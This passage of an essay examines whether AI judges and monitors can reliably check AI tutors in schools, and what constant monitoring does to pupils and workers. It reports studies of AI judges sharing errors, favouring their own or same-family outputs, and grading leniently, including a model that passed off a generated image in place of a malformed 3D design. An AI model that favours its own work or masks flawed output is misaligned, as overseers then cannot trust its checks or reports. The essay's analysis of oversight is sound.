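Here *k* is the number of judges and *φ* is the average correlation between their errors. The formula follows from the one for averaging test scores with shared errors. With nine judges and a *φ* of 0.39, the panel is equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges of the same kind cannot raise this above 1/*φ*, or about 2.6.

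Those figures come from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), which tested nine judges from seven model families. In the main tasks, each judge read short passages and decided, for example, whether one statement followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labeled each item, and Kohli counted a judge as wrong if it disagreed with the most common human answer. The panel's accuracy was 8 to 22 percentage points lower than it would have been with independent errors, and the panel did not do meaningfully better than its best single judge on any dataset. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas nine independent judges that were each wrong half the time would all be wrong on about two.

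Some of those errors may be reasonable opinions, since people also disagree about many of these items. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, therefore measured how closely a panel of AI judges reproduces the split in people's answers. On three tasks, 32 judges did this about as well as 2.3, 3.8 and 3.4 people chosen at random. They estimate that even an unlimited number of similar judges would do no better than four people on any of the tasks.

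Other panels did somewhat better. Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had ten judges compare pairs of chatbot answers. The average correlation between their errors was 0.21, so the ten were worth about 3.5 independent judges. On two other datasets they were worth 3.4 and 2.9. A unanimous verdict from such a panel is therefore much weaker evidence than one from ten independent judges.

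A majority vote can be less accurate than the best judge alone if that judge is much better than the rest. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. The best model got 90.5 percent right, but the majority answer was right on only 84.3 percent. At least one model gave the right answer on 98.4 percent of the questions, but there was no way to tell from the votes which model to trust.

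In contrast, the panel in *SynthAVE* (2026), which checks product data for online shops, outperformed each of its members, although its 21 judges were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes. Some judges used the same model family with different prompts. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a family and 0.34 between families, so adding a judge from a new family helped more than adding another prompt for a family already on the panel.

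### Why better models make similar mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared hundreds of models using two public leaderboards and a résumé-rating test, and found that models often choose the same wrong answer. In the most surprising case, a Google model and one from the company Writer both got about 22 percent of the questions wrong and gave the same answer to 99.87 percent of those. Neither company had said that the models were related. Two models choosing at random among three wrong options would have matched a third of the time.

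More accurate models tended to agree more on their errors. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend after adjusting for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. A likely reason is that better models stop making careless mistakes, which differ from model to model. The remaining errors are on questions that have a tempting wrong answer or on which the models' common sources are wrong. The models in both studies are now old, but in the Colombian test, from October 2026, models that missed a question still chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time.

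Despite this trend, two better models can still miss fewer mistakes between them. Suppose two models are each wrong 20 percent of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.3. Both will be wrong on 8.8 percent of cases. If two newer models are each wrong only 5 percent of the time but their errors have a correlation of 0.6, both will be wrong on 3.1 percent, so the newer pair is safer overall. But when one of the newer models makes a mistake, the other will make it too 62 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent for the older pair, so the second model is a weaker check on the first.

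All these studies use questions with known or widely agreed answers, because otherwise researchers could not count the errors. If a district asks two AI systems whether its tutors are making children more curious, it can see only whether they agree. The district learns from a disagreement that at least one system is wrong, but both could be wrong even when they agree, and it cannot calculate *φ* to find out how likely that is.

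The causes of shared errors probably carry over, since the models will still have learned from similar material and some children will still be hard to judge, but the size of the correlation may differ. It could be higher for curiosity than for law, because models may have learned the same opinions about what a curious child sounds like and had no answer key to correct them. Optimization could raise it further, because if the district keeps the tutors that an AI examiner rates highest, it will tend to keep those whose faults the examiner fails to detect.

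### Models that prefer their own work

A checker can also favor the system it checks. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six recent models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, yet the models ranked their own output above better work by people.

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studied self-preference bias, a model's tendency to favor its own outputs when judging, in 20 models. According to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), the study found that greater capability did not reduce this bias and could make it worse.

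Using a different model as the judge does not always prevent bias. The judges in *Who Judges Matters* (2026) never rated their own answers, but they favored answers from their own model family in all four families tested. Goel and colleagues found that judges also favor models whose mistakes resemble their own. They had nine judges mark answers from 39 models without an answer key. One judge, a large Qwen model, marked a smaller Qwen model right 71 percent of the time and a large Llama model right 67 percent of the time, even though the smaller Qwen model had scored 41 percent and the Llama model 51 percent on a multiple-choice version with known answers.

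An AI judge without an answer key has to rely on its own knowledge, so it will accept a wrong answer that it would have given itself, even if it has no separate bias toward its own output.

Some measured self-preference is legitimate. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a strong model judging its own answers against those of a much weaker model may correctly prefer its own every time. Researchers therefore need a separate judgment of quality before they can call the preference a bias. Epoch AI had one because its staff graded the work by hand.

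### Who chooses and pays the checker

Financial auditors can lack independence even when they know enough to find a mistake. A company pays the firm that audits its accounts, so the firm may lose a client if it is strict. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the following year, after Andersen had approved accounts that hid much of its debt. A 2002 US law stopped auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit and had a committee of the company's board choose the auditor, but the company still pays for the audit.

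Hiring a second auditor on the same terms would not solve this. Two firms that share no staff or software can still both have an incentive to accept the same doubtful figure, so their errors would be correlated.

A company that chooses its own AI examiner can pick one whose errors favor it. This can happen even if the examiner earns no fees, has no other motive to be lenient, and hasn't been told to be. Suppose a tutoring company can choose among ten examiners whose pass rates vary around the average with a standard deviation of 5 points. If it tries them all and keeps the most lenient, it can expect a pass rate about 8 points above average. The district can prevent this by choosing and paying for the examiner itself.

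The legal scholars Urs Gasser and Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and their coauthor Fabienne Marco describe a broader version of the problem in an essay for Issues in Science and Technology. They argue that the tests used to verify AI models are "not external to the objects being measured", because the tests and the models develop in the same environment and shape each other. They call the result a measurement trap, in which a model learns to perform for the test and the test increasingly measures only that skill. They compare it to paying programmers by the line, which encourages long, repetitive code. They favor governing AI through continuing inquiry rather than a fixed set of benchmarks.

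The essay gives a good reason to suspect that AI's tests and its faults are related, but it does not show how closely. This is clearly a problem for a test that a developer writes, publishes and trains against, but much less of one for a test that outsiders write from scratch, keep secret until use and grade by hand.

### When a correlated check is still worth having

Optimists can reply that a checker can be useful without being independent. Suppose a tutor passes 1,000 pupils, 100 of whom do not understand fractions. An independent examiner that misses one such pupil in ten would catch 90. An examiner that shares many of the tutor's blind spots and misses six in ten would still catch 40, perhaps for a few dollars.

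The reply is correct, but the district also needs to know how reliable the check is. If it assumed independence, it would expect the check to have missed 10 pupils when it had actually missed 60. Catalini, Hui and Wu's model includes a cost for this kind of false confidence.

A few trusted assessments can reveal that the examiner is not independent. If the examiner passes all 900 pupils who understand, 960 pupils will have passed both checks, including the 60 who do not understand. Teachers who assessed 100 of the 960 at random would find about six who did not understand, compared with about one if the examiner had been independent. These assessments would take 100 hours for each version of the tutor.

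Comparison with human ratings has exposed errors that AI judges share. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), AI judges' ratings of how models behaved tended to match the models' descriptions of themselves, but people's ratings of the same behavior did not. The AI judges also relied too much on length when rating how wordy an answer was. Their ratings correlated at 0.87 with word count, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings. Additional AI judges would probably have had the same tendencies, so adding them would not have revealed either problem.

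The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an AI judge that was too lenient when it graded newer models. The judge assessed whether AI had completed real freelance projects, such as redesigning a ring or animating an advertisement, as well as a paid professional would. The Center adjusted the judge until its overall pass rate for four older models matched that of human graders, about 3 percent. The judge then passed 17.9 percent of the projects by GPT-5.5 and 18.8 percent of those by Opus 4.8, both newer models, while human graders passed 6.3 and 8.3 percent.

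One of GPT-5.5's projects included an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom. The model had made the picture with an image generator, and the 3D design it was supposed to show was malformed. A judge has to open the design in professional software and inspect it to discover this, which is the kind of work that AI agents still do badly. The AI judge therefore shared a weakness with the models it was grading. It still ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did, so it was useful for tracking which model was better, but not for deciding whether the work was good enough to sell.

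### Different methods instead of more models

A district can also look for checkers whose errors have different causes. Li and colleagues replaced one or two members of small panels to get a wider range of errors. They removed models ranked among the six most accurate and added models ranked 15th or lower. The panels' diversity, measured in equivalent human raters, rose by 25 to 56 percent, and their accuracy also rose slightly. Replacing a strong judge that repeats the others' mistakes with a weaker one that makes different mistakes can therefore improve a panel.

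Using a different kind of AI does not guarantee an independent check. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared ordinary language models with a cheaper, faster model built for making decisions. In 73 of the 84 cases where the decision model was confident and wrong, the median rating from three language models was wrong in the same way.

By the Kish formula, adding a tenth AI judge to Kohli's nine would raise the panel's value from about 2.18 independent votes to 2.22. Adding one equally accurate teacher whose errors are unrelated to theirs could raise it to 3.18, which is more than any number of AI judges could reach. To get the full gain, the district would have to give the teacher's opinion nearly a third of the total weight. If the teacher counted as one vote in ten, the panel would be worth only about 2.6 independent votes.

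*JuryProbe* (2026) uses a similar idea to decide when agreement among a panel of AI judges is not enough. It identifies cases where the judges are likely to accept the same false claim and checks those cases against outside evidence instead of asking more judges. A district could likewise have a teacher visit a class whenever every AI system reports excellent progress but the pupils avoid the subject when given a choice.

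Physical measurements, such as the night lights that economists compare with official growth figures, can be even more independent. A language model's errors about nutrition do not affect the reading on a scale. Such checks are strongest for things like pollution, buildings and children's weight. A classroom sensor could record who was speaking, but an AI system would still have to judge whether the children were learning, which would bring back the errors the sensor was meant to avoid.

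For learning, the best independent check is probably still a teacher who works through new problems with a child. The teacher's judgment can lose its independence if the teacher sees the AI's rating first and is inclined to trust it. The district can avoid this at no extra cost by having teachers record their own judgments before they see the AI's.

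## What constant measurement does to the people measured

A school district whose teachers don't have time for long conversations with pupils could use machines to measure the pupils all day. Their tablets already record how fast they type and when they give up, and cameras and wristbands could record their facial expressions, heart rate and sleep. AI could use these records to estimate each day how each child feels. The optimists' fifth premise is that people can bear being measured this constantly.

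### How AI infers moods

A phone can log where its owner goes, how often they unlock it and how much they call people. Researchers train models to predict volunteers' answers to depression questionnaires from these records, much as they train models to predict household survey answers from satellite images. A model saves effort only if it works for people who have not filled in a questionnaire.

The GLOBEM project tested whether methods of detecting depression work on new groups of people, using phone and wristband data from more than 500 people at two institutions over two years. In 2022 Xuhai Xu and colleagues rebuilt nine published methods and added eight general techniques for making models work on new data. When they trained a method on one group and tested it on another, it did barely better than always giving the more common answer. If 55 of 100 students are not depressed, a program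 that calls everyone "not depressed" is right 55 percent of the time but finds nobody who needs help. The researchers' own new method was only slightly more accurate than the others. They suspected that differences between individuals were the main obstacle. For example, one student may stay in her room because she is depressed and another because she has exams.

Adler and colleagues similarly reported in 2024 that these tools work well in small groups of similar people but worse in large, diverse ones, because a behavior that is associated with depression in one group may not be in another. Their model rated some groups with depression as lower risk than healthier groups.

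Cameras have a similar problem. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, who led a large 2019 review of research on facial expressions, has said that people scowl less than 30 percent of the time when they are angry. Suppose 10 of 100 pupils are angry and 3 of them scowl, while 9 of the other 90 scowl because they are concentrating. Software that treats a scowl as anger will flag 12 pupils and be wrong about 9 of them.

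Employers use such tools anyway. An analysis for the California Assembly describes webcams used to judge employees' attention from their faces and movements. It also calls inferring emotions scientifically questionable. Burger King has announced an AI chatbot for its headsets that tracks whether cashiers say "please" and "thank you", according to Scientific American's *Bosses are using AI to spy on employees' productivity*.

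### Reactivity and the Hawthorne effect

Even an accurate sensor can change what it measures, an effect called reactivity. Unlike gaming, reactivity needs no reward or plan. A pupil who goes quiet because a microphone makes her nervous is reacting to it, and would do so even if nothing depended on the result, whereas memorizing phrases that sound curious is gaming the measure.

The most famous example comes from the Hawthorne Works, a factory near Chicago that made telephone equipment. Between 1924 and 1927, researchers changed the lighting there, and output reportedly rose whether they made it brighter or dimmer. Later writers concluded that the workers had responded to the attention. The economists Steven Levitt and John List found the original data and published a reanalysis in 2011. The researchers had always changed the lights on a Sunday, when the factory was closed, and output rose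 on Mondays even in weeks when the lighting stayed the same. Levitt and List found only slight evidence that being studied made people work harder.

Better evidence comes from experiments that vary how much people are measured. In a 2007 trial of ginkgo as a treatment for dementia, McCarney and colleagues randomly assigned patients to frequent or infrequent assessments. The patients assessed more often did better on a test of mental functioning at the end.

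*Reducing bias in trials due to reactions to measurement* (French, Miles and colleagues, 2021) reviews the wider research on health. Asking people about a behavior changes it slightly. Pedometers lead people to walk more, particularly if they can read the step count. In randomized studies, people who filled in questionnaires about the consequences of illness reported more anxiety than people who did not. French and colleagues think the resulting bias in trials is often small enough to ignore. That is reassuring about a few questionnaires, but it is much weaker evidence about devices that measure people continuously.

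### Monitoring at work

Most evidence on continuous monitoring comes from workplaces. In 2022 the management researcher Daniel Ravid and colleagues combined studies of more than 23,000 people, including call center staff, office workers and police. According to Scientific American, they found no correlation between the level of monitoring and performance, but every kind of monitoring tended to increase stress. Workers who understood how and why their employers monitored them were more satisfied than those who got little explanation, and thought the monitoring was fairer. In a separate review, *Electronic Monitoring at Work*, König (2024) also judged the overall effect on performance to be neutral.

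The harm appears to be modest on average. *An expanded view on electronic monitoring*, by Siegel, König and Jörg, surveyed 391 workers at 29 German companies and counted how many of 15 monitoring techniques each worker reported. Between companies, each extra technique was associated with 0.10 points more stress on a five-point scale (95 percent interval 0.03 to 0.18), so five more would go with half a point. The study found no link with job satisfaction or engagement, and no clear sign that consultative managers or influential works councils, which represent employees, weakened the link with stress. The survey cannot show that monitoring caused the stress, since companies where the work is already stressful may monitor more.

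Averages also hide large differences between cases. In a 2024 study of remote workers on Upwork, a freelancing site, top performers' productivity fell by nearly 20 percent when they were allowed to switch off monitoring software without being told why. It did not fall when they were told they had earned this by doing good work. A 2020 study found that electronically monitored truck drivers broke the limits on driving hours less often but crashed more, possibly because they hurried to finish in time. *As workplace surveillance grows, experts say it's good to know the ways* (Bussewitz, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes a pharmacist whose managers tracked her appointments and told her to spend less time with patients. She often worked through interpreters with chronically ill patients, so a long appointment could be a sign of good care.

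Software now also assigns and evaluates work, a practice researchers call algorithmic management. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) cites surveys that put its adoption at 90 percent in the US and 79 percent across European countries. In those surveys, 23 percent reported harm to job satisfaction and 29 percent felt uncomfortable with monitoring. But people may object more to the idea than to the experience. The review describes an online experiment in which participants worked for either an AI or a human manager. Performance, motivation and sense of fairness did not differ significantly between the two groups, yet in a survey people strongly disapproved of replacing human managers with AI.

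How well workers understand algorithmic control may matter as much as how strong it is. *When Algorithms Manage Humans* (2025), a study of gig workers, found that good treatment improved performance least when an algorithm exerted some control but workers could not understand it. Good treatment helped more when control was light, or when control was strong but the rules were clear and workers could get mistakes corrected.

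### What people stop searching for

Some people respond to monitoring by avoiding a subject, which lawyers call a chilling effect. In June 2013 Edward Snowden disclosed that the US National Security Agency was collecting internet data on a huge scale. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney found that views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell by about 20 percent after the disclosure, and that a rising trend in views turned into a falling one.

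That figure is open to dispute because the Boston Marathon bombing, less than two months before the disclosures, probably raised interest in terrorism, so some decline was likely anyway. Penney compared these articles with articles on other subjects, which helps to rule out a general fall in Wikipedia reading but not a fall in curiosity about terrorism.

*Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (Marthews and Tucker, 2014) compared searches for 282 terms on Google in eleven countries. In Lawfare's *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance*, Tucker says that US searches for terms likely to interest the government fell by about 5 percent. In other countries, people also searched less for personally sensitive terms such as "eating disorder". *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014), on the statistics blog StatsChat, called claims that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden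 words a "wild exaggeration". But it accepted that there had been a small, definite change, since these searches declined slightly while searches in general kept growing.

A small effect could still spoil a measure of distress. Suppose 2,000 pupils a month write something on their school tablets that suggests they are unhappy. The district then announces that AI will read pupils' messages to find children who need help, and a fifth of these pupils stop doing so. The count falls to 1,600. The district may conclude that its pupils are happier, even though 400 unhappy children have become harder to find and may also have stopped confiding in their friends.

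### Why full coverage hides the damage

Monitoring can therefore cost people twice, by lowering their welfare and by distorting the reading of it. If *W* is what average well-being would be without monitoring, *h* is the harm that monitoring does and *r* is the distortion it adds, the district's reading is

*M = W − h + r*

Suppose pupils' well-being would average 70 out of 100 if nobody monitored them. Monitoring makes them anxious and lowers the true average to 66, but they also act more cheerfully when they know they are being monitored, which adds 6 points and brings the reading to 72. If the district monitors everyone, it cannot tell this from a case where well-being really is 72 and monitoring has no effect. A reading from before the monitoring began would help only if nothing else had changed since then, and some children may have no such reading because they have had these devices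 since they started school.

The district could measure the harm by leaving some randomly chosen pupils unmonitored, then giving both groups the same short, anonymous questionnaire. If the unmonitored pupils average 70 and the monitored ones 66, monitoring has lowered the average by 4 points. The questionnaire may cause some reactivity too, but if it raises everyone's answers by 3 points, the averages become 73 and 69 and the difference is still 4. For this reason, French and colleagues recommend measuring all groups in a trial identically. The distortion would be harder to measure, because the monitored pupils' reading of 72 would then seem 3 points too high instead of 6.

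If well-being has a standard deviation of 20 points, then by the formula for trials of tutors, about 400 pupils in each group are enough to detect a 4-point drop in well-being. So the district could monitor more than 99 percent of its pupils and still detect the average effect. If children without devices also held back around friends who had them, the district would need to exempt whole schools rather than individual pupils.

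Measurement can distort trials of the tutors as well. If regular AI conversations about books lead children to read more, they may improve reading among both tutored and untutored children, leaving less room for the tutor to improve it further. French and colleagues describe a design that can detect this, in which researchers randomly decide who gets the program and, separately, who gets an initial assessment. They consider the design worthwhile only when there are several reasons to suspect such a distortion.

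### Measuring fewer people

Optimists can answer that good measurement doesn't require constant surveillance. To estimate average well-being, the district could have a teacher or an AI interview 400 random pupils a month. If scores had a standard deviation of 20 points, the margin of error would be about 2 points. Each pupil would have a 0.4 percent chance of being chosen in any month, so after 130 months of school about 60 percent would never have been interviewed.

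Sampling reduces intrusion only if the district also limits what it collects. If every tablet records everything and reviewers listen to 1 percent of the recordings, every child is still being recorded all the time. Sampling also cannot find a particular child who is in danger, and finding such children is the main argument for monitoring everyone's messages. Finding individuals requires more intrusion than learning how pupils are doing overall.

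Another option is to process data on the device. A tablet could calculate a child's weekly score, delete the recording and send only the score, or use encryption that reveals only the total for a school. This may also reduce reactivity. FAU's *Article published* (2025) describes an experiment in which 886 people responding to imagined workplaces expected more invasion of privacy and felt more anxious about being judged when managers could see the data. But deleting the recordings also makes the scores harder to check. If the model scores a regional accent as sadness, nobody can listen to the recording to find the error, so the district would still need volunteers to share their recordings with human raters.

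### Differential privacy

Even an average can expose someone. If a school publishes its average score before and after one child joins, anyone who knows the number of pupils can work out that child's score. Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise to what the district publishes. Take two sets of records that differ in only one person's data. A method *A* is differentially private if, for every set of possible results,

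*P(A gives a result in the set, first records) ≤ e^ε × P(A gives a result in the set, second records)*

The number *ε* (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection. At an *ε* of 0.1, changing one child's data can make any published result at most about 10.5 percent more likely. At an *ε* of 1, the same change can make a result up to 2.7 times as likely, which is much weaker protection.

For an average, the usual method draws the noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls away on both sides. If scores run from 0 to *R* and there are *n* people, changing one person's score can move the average by at most *R/n*. The noise therefore needs a scale of

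*b = R / (nε)*

and its standard deviation is √2 times *b*, as *Prospect Theoretic Analysis of Privacy-Preserving Mechanism* (2019) sets out. For scores from 0 to 100, the typical error from the noise is:

| Group | Pupils | Noise in points, *ε* = 0.1 | Noise in points, *ε* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole district | 100,000 | 0.014 | 0.0014 |
| One school | 500 | 2.8 | 0.28 |
| One class | 25 | 57 | 5.7 |

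The noise barely affects figures for a large population. For a class of 25 under strong privacy protection, it is larger than any difference the district could hope to detect. The method is meant to work this way, because a figure that revealed a lot about 25 children would also reveal something about each of them.

*Finite Sample Differentially Private Confidence Intervals* (Karwa and Vadhan, 2017) explains that this noise shrinks in proportion to the sample size, *n*, while ordinary sampling error shrinks only in proportion to its square root. Privacy therefore adds almost nothing to the total error in very large samples. With these scores and an *ε* of 0.1, the two errors are equal at 5,000 people, and below that the privacy noise is larger. Analysts who ignore this noise can make dangerous mistakes. The paper cites 2014 research in which careless use of differential privacy to calculate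 doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, would have given patients unsafe amounts.

This is awkward for the optimists, because many of the failures they hope to catch affect small groups. If the district runs a thousand versions of its tutor with 100 pupils each, the noise in each version's average is 14 points at an *ε* of 0.1. Publishing results repeatedly requires more noise, because the privacy losses add up. To publish monthly averages for a year within a total *ε* of 0.1, the district would have to add twelve times as much noise each month, or about 34 points for a school of 500.

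Sampling and differential privacy can reinforce each other if nobody can find out who was in the sample. *Accuracy Gains from Privacy Amplification Through Sampling for Differential Privacy* (2021) gives the value of *ε* that analysts can use for a random sample of *n* people from a population of *N*:

*ε_n = log(1 + (N/n)(e^ε − 1))*

If 1,000 of the 100,000 pupils are sampled and the overall *ε* is 0.1, the *ε* applied to the sample can be 2.44, so the noise is only about 0.06 points. Sampling error adds 0.63 points, which is why the paper concludes that a protected sample is unlikely to be more accurate than protected data on everyone. But an error of 0.63 points is small enough for most decisions, and sampling leaves the other 99,000 pupils unmeasured.

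All these figures assume that families trust the office that holds the true scores. If they don't, each tablet can add noise before it sends anything, but the noise must then be large enough to hide one child's score completely. At an *ε* of 1, this raises the typical error from 0.0014 to 0.45 points for the district and from 0.28 to 6.3 points for a school. None of these methods stops a child from feeling watched, although a privacy guarantee she understands and believes might help.

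### What the law allows

The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Companies that break the ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of their worldwide turnover. The Act entered into force on August 1, 2024 (Smuha, *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689*), and the ban has applied since February 2, 2025. In guidelines issued that month, the European Commission interpreted the exceptions narrowly. They do not cover general monitoring of stress or well-being, which the district would want.

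The ban applies to inferences from biometric data, such as a face, a voice or a way of typing. It does not cover physical states such as tiredness, so a system that detects a pilot falling asleep is allowed. An AI interviewer in a European school could not infer a pupil's mood from her voice, but the ban would not stop it from using the words she typed, though other laws, including data protection law, might.

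People who work through apps, such as delivery drivers, have broader protection. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024) bars platforms from using automated monitoring or decision systems to process any personal data on workers' emotional or psychological state. It also bars them from processing data on private conversations and from collecting data when people are not working or offering to work. A worker's consent does not lift the ban, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2024), which matters because someone who needs the job may find it hard to refuse. Member states had until December 2, 2026, to write the directive into national law (Ius Laboris, *EU Platform Work Directive*, 2026).

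California passed a similar law for employees on September 30, 2026. *AB 1883* (CalMatters, 2026) forbids employers to use AI surveillance tools to recognize, infer or predict emotional states, or to collect data from the nervous system. It exempts some aircraft, space and defense work under federal rules. Legislators removed wider limits from earlier versions, such as a ban on inferring workers' religion or disability. The law covers a school district's teachers, who are employees, but not its pupils.

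The penalty is up to $500 for each violation, although courts can also award further damages and order the employer to stop. If a violation had a 1 percent chance of detection, the expected penalty would be at most $5, so the penalty alone would deter only employers who gained less than that.

Detection is difficult because workers often don't know what their employers collect. *Are You Sure You're Not Being Surveilled At Work?* (Lansing, 2026) describes a report by research and labor groups, based on the experiences of 25 California workers, that found monitoring in many industries, often without employees' knowledge or consent. Bussewitz reports that an investigation by three universities found that common monitoring programs had passed workers' names, email addresses and other details to hundreds of outside companies without clearly disclosing it. A pupil's family would have just as much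 trouble finding out where her mood scores had gone.
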